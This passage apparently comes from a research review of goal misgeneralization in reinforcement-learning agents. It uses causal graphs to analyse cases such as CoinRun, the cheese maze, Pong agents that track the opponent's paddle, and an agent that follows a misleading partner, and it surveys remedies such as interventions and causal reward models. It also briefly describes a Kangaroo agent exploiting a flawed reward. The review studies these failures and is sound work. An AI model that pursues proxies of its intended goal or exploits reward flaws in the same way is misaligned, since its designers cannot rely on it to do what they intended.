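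A made-up example shows how much depends on the agent never having had a bad partner in training. Suppose that 1 training partner in 1,000 had been an anti-expert, who leads the agent into a wrong sphere every time, and that an agent with a good partner still enters a wrong sphere by accident on 5% of its visits. Each penalty then multiplies the odds of having a bad partner by 20. Three penalties in a row raise the odds from 1 to 999 to about 8 to 1, so an ideal learner would be 89% sure that it should stop following. With no bad partners in training, the starting odds are zero, and no number of penalties can raise them.

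The objection explains the behaviour well, but it doesn't rule out goal misgeneralization. Running right was also an excellent policy while every coin was on the right. The result is a failure because the designers wanted the agent to visit the spheres in the correct order, and it didn't.

The objection is more persuasive as a doubt about the word *goal*. The agent may have been trying to visit the correct spheres all along, with an unshakeable belief that its partner knew the order. This reading was less plausible in CoinRun, where the coin was on the screen. It is hard to rule out here because the agent can't see the order and has to rely on some other cue. The four plotted episodes don't settle the matter, since an agent with this belief would copy a bot that turned wrong midway, just as a pure follower would. The definition used by Shah and colleagues covers both agents.

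Their definition also requires that the agent was capable of the intended task, and it's unclear whether it was. With an anti-expert from the start, an agent can succeed only by experimenting or by working backwards from the partner's mistakes. The main agent couldn't solve the task alone, so it apparently couldn't experiment. Perhaps it could have learned to with a little tuning. This is plausible because, in the small world, an agent that already followed and remembered went on to experiment, while agents without a partner never did. But nobody has tried it with the main agent.

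This difficulty doesn't arise with the bot that turned wrong midway. By then the agent had seen the correct route and only had to keep following it, which it could do when the bot disappeared. Under the stricter definition, this single plotted episode is therefore a better example than the more famous anti-expert, although there is much less evidence for it.

The team wanted the agent to learn from partners it had never met, and it did. They recorded one of their own members walking the correct routes and replayed the recordings as a partner. Although the agent had trained only with scripted bots, it reached a CT of 0.85 with this human partner on flat worlds with four spheres. It would therefore be too simple to say that the agent should have been more suspicious of strangers, since the readiness to follow that let a bot mislead it also let it learn from a person who knew the way.

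### Partners worth doubting

In discussing their results, Bhoopchand and colleagues say that the agent shows "objective misgeneralisation". They call this unsurprising, since the agent had met only near-perfect experts. They propose training it with a variety of partners, including noisy ones and ones whose objectives differ from its own. This should teach the agent selective social learning, which means deciding whom to learn from, what to learn from them and when to explore for itself. The journal version repeats the proposal, but neither version tests it.

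The program that adjusted the difficulty of the main agent's training controlled seven settings, including the size of the world, the density of obstacles, the speed of the bot and how often it disappeared. None of them affected whether the bot was right, so its path always matched the hidden order, however wide the ranges of the settings became.

The proposed remedy would add a variable to the graph:

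```
partner's reliability  --->  partner's path
hidden order           --->  partner's path
```

The partner's reliability changes how the order affects the partner's path. The agent can't observe the order or the reliability directly, but it can infer the reliability from its rewards. An agent trained with both good and bad partners would have reason to attribute a run of penalties to the partner rather than to its own clumsiness.

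The choice of partners would probably matter. If all the bad ones were anti-experts, an agent might learn to reverse what it saw, which wouldn't help with a partner that moved at random. If every bad partner were bad from the first step, the agent might learn to judge its partner only at the start of the episode, and it would still fail when a good partner turned wrong midway. The agent would also need something better to do once it stopped following, and agents trained alone learned only to avoid the spheres. It might therefore be best to introduce unreliable partners gradually, after the agent has learned to go from sphere to sphere.

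The program that adjusts the difficulty would also need to change. An agent gains little from an unreliable partner, so CT would be low in episodes with unreliable partners even if the agent behaved perfectly. If the program controlled the share of unreliable partners, it would respond to the low CT as if the task had become too hard, and remove the partners that the agent needed in training.

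## How the graphs compare and what they leave undecided

In each of the seven demonstrations, something in training made the proxy variable a reliable guide to the goal variable, and a later change made it unreliable. The table compares the cases.

| Case | Goal variable | Proxy variable | What tied them in training | What changed at test | Rival explanation that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
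| CoinRun | Coin's position | End of the level, or the direction towards it | The generator put the coin at the end | Coin in a random place | The agent moves away from its starting point |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese's position | Upper right corner | The generator put the cheese in or near the corner | Cheese in a random place | The mouse seeks cheese, but only when it is near |
| Maze with a yellow line | Position of a line | Position of something yellow | One object had both features | A yellow gem and a red line in separate places | The mouse sees one object better than the other |
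| Keys and chests | Chests opened | Keys collected | Keys open chests, and chests were plentiful | Twice as many keys as chests | The agent had little practice in finding rare chests |
| Monster Gridworld | Apples eaten and hits avoided | Shields collected | Shields prevent hits, and monsters were nearly always present | Longer episodes, in which the monsters ran out | Late time steps were unfamiliar |
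| Tree Gridworld | Trees collected over the long run | Trees collected now | The unskilled agent left the forest full | The agent became skilled and thinned the forest | The agent was wrong about regrowth |
| Cultural transmission | Hidden order of the spheres | Partner's path | The hidden order determined the path | A partner that followed a wrong order | The agent sought the right spheres but trusted its partner |

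### Confounded, spurious or neither

Researchers often call proxies like these confounded or spurious. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) calls a correlation spurious if it comes from a confounder and neither variable causes the other. In the paper's example, a self-driving car usually meets heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Darkness doesn't reduce traffic; the correlation comes from the sun and people's daily habits, and a special event at night can break it.

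Cultural transmission fits this definition well, since only the hidden order links the partner's path to the reward.

In CoinRun and the cheese maze, whether the correlation is causal or spurious depends on which two variables we compare. In CoinRun, the position of the end determines the position of the coin, so the correlation between the two positions is causal, but the correlation between *reaching* the end and earning reward is spurious.

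The yellow line example fits less closely. The positions of the colour yellow and the line shape are confounded, but only the designers' intention could make colour the spurious feature and shape the real one.

Keys and shields do affect the reward, although the number of chests or monsters moderates the effect, so neither word fits them. Calling these proxies spurious would suggest that the agent should learn to ignore them, but an agent that ignored keys would never open a chest.

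Tree Gridworld also has a moderated effect, but there the moderator didn't vary because the agent was clumsy, not because of the generator. The word "spurious" applies only to the broader belief that faster chopping is always better in the long run, which was true of nearly every forest the early agent saw.

### What training would have to vary

These differences determine which part of the training environment needs more variety. Placing the coin or the cheese elsewhere breaks a placement rule. Moving the keys around would not help in a maze that still has three keys and ten chests, because the agent would still never have more keys than chests, so the designers would have to vary the numbers. They would have to keep supplying sparse forests in Tree Gridworld and include partners that are sometimes wrong in cultural transmission. With the yellow line, someone also has to decide which feature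 matters.

Some experimental evidence supports matching the remedy to the type of correlation. Ding and colleagues tested a penalty that pushed the policy to rely on fewer inputs. It made agents more robust when one of two correlated features was irrelevant, but not when both were relevant. The keys game has the same difficulty, because a good policy needs to take account of both keys and chests.

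*The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about language-model agents that store and retrieve past experience. It distinguishes three causal patterns that can produce spurious correlations in an agent's memory, one of which is a common cause recorded in the data. Each pattern needs its own method of detection and correction.

### Pong and the limits of a low score

A causal graph of the environment shows how a proxy can mislead an agent, but not whether the misled agent keeps its skills. The Atari game Pong is a useful comparison. Each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the game's program makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball. Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, discuss agents that estimate the ball's position from that paddle:

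```
ball position      --->  opponent's paddle  --->  observation
ball position      --->  observation        --->  action
action             --->  reward
ball position      --->  reward
```

This graph is almost the same as the one for cultural transmission, with the ball in place of the hidden order and the opponent in place of the partner. The main difference is that the agent can see the ball.

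Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found the problem by inspecting an agent whose policy was a readable decision tree. The agent chose moves by comparing the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. They then had a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames, and found a correlation of 0.996. The image of the ball also flickers, which may make the paddle the more reliable guide. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already suggested that agents trained against an opponent that always tracks the ball use the opponent's paddle as an extra clue.

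Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible while it went on playing, and the agents' scores fell to the level of random play. The agents also did worse when the opponent was visible but stood still as the ball came towards them. In CoinRun, researchers instead hid the goal object, and the score hardly changed. Both results suggest that the policy relied on the proxy, but the CoinRun agent still dodged obstacles and reached the end of the level, while the Pong agents could no longer reliably return the ball.

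Delfosse and colleagues call this goal misalignment. It is less clear whether it meets the definition that Shah and colleagues use, which requires the behaviour at test to be consistent with some other goal. When the opponent is hidden, the agent has nothing to follow, so a random-level score is not evidence of a goal. When the opponent stands still, the agent could be competently keeping level with it and missing the ball as a result, or it could be wandering because the situation is unfamiliar. Both would produce a low score, and the only way to distinguish them would be to measure the distance between the two paddles.

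Maps of which pixels influence the policy do not help much either. In Delfosse and colleagues' maps, all three moving objects appeared important, which gave the false impression that the agents relied on the ball.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, accept that a lower score in a changed game does not prove misalignment, since the new game may be harder. So they test agents on *easier* versions, such as one of Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, in which all the cars stand still. About 130 people each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and a changed version. On average, people did better on the changed version in 13 of the games, while the agents mostly did worse. Even IMPALA, which coped best among the algorithms without a built-in representation of objects, lost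 more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games.

This rules out extra difficulty as the cause, at least for people. But a change that makes a game easier for a person can still produce images that are new to a network. An agent that fails to cross an empty road has relied on something that the change removed, but its failure doesn't show what goal it was pursuing. Blüml and colleagues describe the agents as selecting the right actions for the wrong reasons, a description that fits lost skills as well as lost goals.

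Delfosse and colleagues also include an example where the reward itself is wrong. In Kangaroo, the player is a mother who should rescue her child, but they note that punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. An agent that stays there to punch them is doing well by the reward it received. Adding a reward for moving towards the child corrected this, whereas the Pong agents' reward had no fault.

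### Rewarding an agent for disproving a causal link

Learning the causal structure explicitly may not help when training leaves it unclear, because a program that learns a causal model from ordinary play can make the same kind of mistake as the agent.

Dillies and colleagues encountered this with COMET, a program that reads a game's memory and searches for equations that predict how each value changes. They gave it one human-played game of Pong, about 8,000 steps long. COMET identified the ball's speed correctly but produced a rule in which the opponent moves at that speed. The real rule compares their positions, so the opponent goes down if the ball is below it. The search selected the false rule because it is simpler and nearly always agrees with the real one. Dillies and colleagues propose letting the program alter the ball's speed and check whether this directly changes the opponent's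 movement.

Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, had already trained agents to carry out such checks. Their small gridworld includes food, keys and chests, and eating restores health. In two layouts, the agent usually has a key by the time it eats, so a model learned from ordinary play wrongly includes an arrow from keys to health. To expose the mistake, the agent has to use up its key on a chest and then eat without one.

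The method repeats three steps. First, a program fits each feature of the game as a weighted sum of the features one step earlier, with a penalty for using many of them, and keeps the large weights as arrows. Next, an agent trains on a new reward for finding evidence against these arrows. Finally, the program refits the model with the agent's new experience added.

Volodin and colleagues compared three versions of the new reward. One targets a single arrow. If the model has feature i increasing feature j, the agent receives

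R = (feature i) − (feature j)

so it does best by making the supposed cause high and the supposed effect low. For the false arrow, that means holding keys while its health is low. Another version rewards the agent for setting one feature to a chosen value while changing little else. The last version simply rewards it for reaching situations that the model predicts badly.

Without these rewards, the program almost never found the correct graph in the two misleading layouts. It succeeded more often with them, and rewarding prediction errors worked best in the layout where the researchers compared all three rewards. The other two require choosing the right arrow or feature to test, and with them the program stopped finding good policies as the environment became more complex.

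Random exploration was a poor substitute because the revealing experience can require a long sequence of deliberate moves. If the agent must choose correctly between two actions 20 times in a row, a random policy succeeds about once in a million attempts.

The correct graph, in their definition, is the one with the smallest prediction error under the least favourable policy:

G* = arg min over G of (max over π of L(G, π))

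Here L(G, π) is the error of graph G on the experience that policy π collects. This resembles minimax regret from the cheese maze, except that the policy is the adversary and the causal model must keep its error low on whatever experience the policy collects.

But the method needed a lot of information in advance. The researchers wrote the features by hand, including combinations such as having both food and a key. They also measured whether the program found the right graph, not whether an agent then played better, and an agent with a correct model of keys and chests could still collect useless keys.

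Some experiments would also do lasting harm. In the version of Tree Gridworld where an empty forest never recovers, an agent rewarded for finding out what happens without trees would have to destroy the forest to learn it. If the designers have a copy of the environment, they could test a model safely there.

### Training against changes in a hidden cause

Ding and colleagues leave the false link in the environment and generate artificial experience in which it is broken. Their agents do not observe the hidden cause, and the method never estimates it. It takes a recorded situation, picks one feature at random and replaces that feature's value with the value from another situation. The second situation is the one, within a random batch, that maximises

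(difference in the chosen feature)² / (difference in the other features)²

Suppose the first situation is a sunny road with 40 cars, and the second is a similar road at night with 5. Swapping the number of cars produces a sunny road with 5 cars, which the agent may never have driven on. A learned causal model then predicts the next situation and the reward, and the agent trains on a mixture of real and artificial experience.

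The researchers tested this on eight simulated driving and robot-arm tasks, scaling the scores so that an ordinary agent scored 1 in its training conditions. After the correlation changed, the ordinary agent scored between 0.08 and 0.81, and the new method scored between 0.61 and 1.04. The new method was the best of the eight methods on every task and lost little performance in the original conditions. Methods that train agents against small random disturbances sometimes did worse than ordinary training, presumably because these disturbances leave the larger correlation in place.

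Both parts of the method contributed. In a driving task called Behavior, the score was 1.02 with the full method, 0.66 without the exchanged features and 0.51 without the learned causal graph. Altering 20% to 70% of the experience worked well, but altering more than 80% harmed performance everywhere.

The method can be used without knowing the hidden cause, but the situation must be represented as a short list of meaningful features. Ding and colleagues tested it only on such lists, not on images. An exchange can also break a real causal link, because the method cannot determine beforehand which links are real.

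Predicting the reward creates a further problem for goal misgeneralization. Suppose two CoinRun levels end at positions 50 and 80. The method could create a level that ends at 80 with its coin at 50, the kind of level missing from training. But the model that predicts the reward was trained only on levels with the coin at the end, so it might predict a reward at 80. The ambiguity would then be in the reward model instead of the policy. Computing the reward with the game's own rule would avoid this, provided the rule covers the new situations.

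### More recent methods

A simpler approach is to hide the misleading feature. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes CausalPPO, in which the policy and its critic receive only causally relevant features. Delfosse and colleagues had done much the same in Pong by removing the opponent from their agent's list of objects. The retrained agent could play whether or not the opponent was visible.

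Hiding misleading features requires knowing in advance which ones they are, and it helps only with some ties. It helps in Pong, where the agent can win by watching the ball. Hiding the end wall in CoinRun wouldn't stop an agent from moving right, because it can follow that proxy without seeing a landmark. Hiding the keys would make the keys game nearly unplayable, and hiding the partner would remove the agent's best source of information about the spheres.

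Other work improves the reward model, a network that learns to score answers from human preferences. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses pairs of answers that differ in one chosen attribute to separate attributes that should affect the score from those that only correlate with it. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides the network's representation into a part that should determine the score and a part for features such as length. These methods correct the reward's mechanism, which was already right in the coin and cheese experiments.

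*Spurious Tool Use* also changes the reward, by adding a term for whether a tool was necessary. This could help if some training questions carry the misleading cue without needing the tool. If the cue and the need for the tool always coincided, the new term would favour a policy that follows the cue as much as one that follows the need, like the revised cheese reward when the cheese is always in the corner.

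Volodin and colleagues left open whether a better causal model makes an agent act better. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (October 2026) addresses this question by comparing language-model agents that receive the true causal structure, agents that use a structure recovered from interventions, and agents that predict from observed sequences alone. Including agents that receive the true structure helps separate errors in discovering the structure from any benefit of having it. The paper treats most of its agent results as diagnostic comparisons rather than precise rankings.

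All of these methods need outside information. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) states that causal methods in general need additional assumptions or prior knowledge, because a learner cannot get beyond correlation from data alone. In the cases here, the outside information might be a list of features, permission to experiment or a reward rule for unfamiliar situations. Deng and colleagues likewise warn that causal inference is only as good as its assumptions.

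### Choosing the variables

The same objection applies to the reconstructed graphs, because whoever draws a graph decides what counts as a variable. In CoinRun, "end of the level" looked like one variable until researchers made the wall permeable and had to treat the wall and the direction as separate variables. Someone who had never thought of splitting it would have had no reason to try that experiment.

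Variables that are too coarse can even make the graph depend on the policy. Volodin and colleagues give an example that we can picture as a building with two doors. The doors lead to separate rooms that look identical, and each room has its own exit. If an agent takes the left door with probability p, then after seeing the room it leaves by the left exit with probability p. An agent that took the left door more or less often would find a different relationship between the room's appearance and the exit, although the building hasn't changed. Including the door in the model fixes this, but someone has to realise that the door matters.

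Even with sensible variables, several proxies usually still fit the agent's behavior after a single test. Suppose there are eight possible proxies, an agent follows exactly one of them, and each test has two possible outcomes. At least three tests are needed to guarantee identifying the proxy, because two tests have only four combinations of outcomes. Real agents are harder to classify, since they may follow a mixture of proxies, and agents trained with different random seeds may follow different ones.

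### How low is a low reward?

Marklund and colleagues point out that neither definition of goal misgeneralization specifies a reference value for judging whether a reward is low. The choice of reference value can change whether a reward counts as low. In the replication by Armstrong and colleagues, the standard CoinRun agent collected about 59% of the randomly placed coins. That is 41 percentage points below a perfect score and 4 points above random rightward moves. It is also 59 points above having no agent, since no coins would be collected if nobody played. Marklund and colleagues compare the agent with having no agent, and by that standard the most famous example of goal misgeneralization is beneficial.

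In most of the other cases, the agent also does no worse than no agent. A mouse that runs to an empty corner earns nothing, which is what having no mouse would earn. The tree-chopper clears its forest, but it still collects some trees and would get no reward for leaving trees standing. Only the agent that follows the anti-expert clearly does worse than no agent, because it keeps losing points.

To measure how bad a detrimental outcome is, Marklund and colleagues add a second reference, the orthogonal value. This is the value of a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. They illustrate it with the game Minecraft, where blocks arranged at random would almost never form the city that a player has spent years building. With V₀ as the value without an agent and V⊥ as the orthogonal value, a performance V is catastrophic to degree η if

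V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V₀

In the gridworld example, V₀ is about 7.8 and V⊥ is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 has destroyed half the value that would exist without it. The scale is meaningful only if V₀ is greater than V⊥. CoinRun has no negative rewards and nothing of value before the agent arrives, so it cannot be used to study catastrophe in this sense.

The criticism affects what we call a failure and how seriously we take it, but not the causal findings. We can test whether the agent responds to the coin by comparing its behaviour with the coin visible and invisible, which requires no threshold.

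### Which test would settle a dispute

The graphs leave much to the modeller, and their main use beyond a careful description of each experiment is in planning the next one. If two explanations of an agent's behaviour name different variables, the graph shows which mechanism to replace to change one variable without changing the other.

For Pong, such a test could distinguish a misdirected skill from a lost one. While the ball travels towards the agent, the opponent's paddle would follow it as usual, but 20 pixels too high, which is more than the 16-pixel height of the agent's paddle. An agent that goes by the ball would still return it. An agent that goes by the opponent would miss by roughly the same distance each time, which would show that it can still place its paddle accurately. An agent that had lost its skill would miss by varying amounts in both directions. This test would be easier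 to interpret than one in which the opponent disappears or stops, because the opponent keeps moving in a familiar way.

The graph also shows that this experiment could not distinguish an agent that aims to keep level with its opponent from one that aims for the ball but judges the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. Both would make the same moves wherever the experimenters put that paddle. Telling them apart would require evidence from inside the policy, or from how the policy changes with further training.
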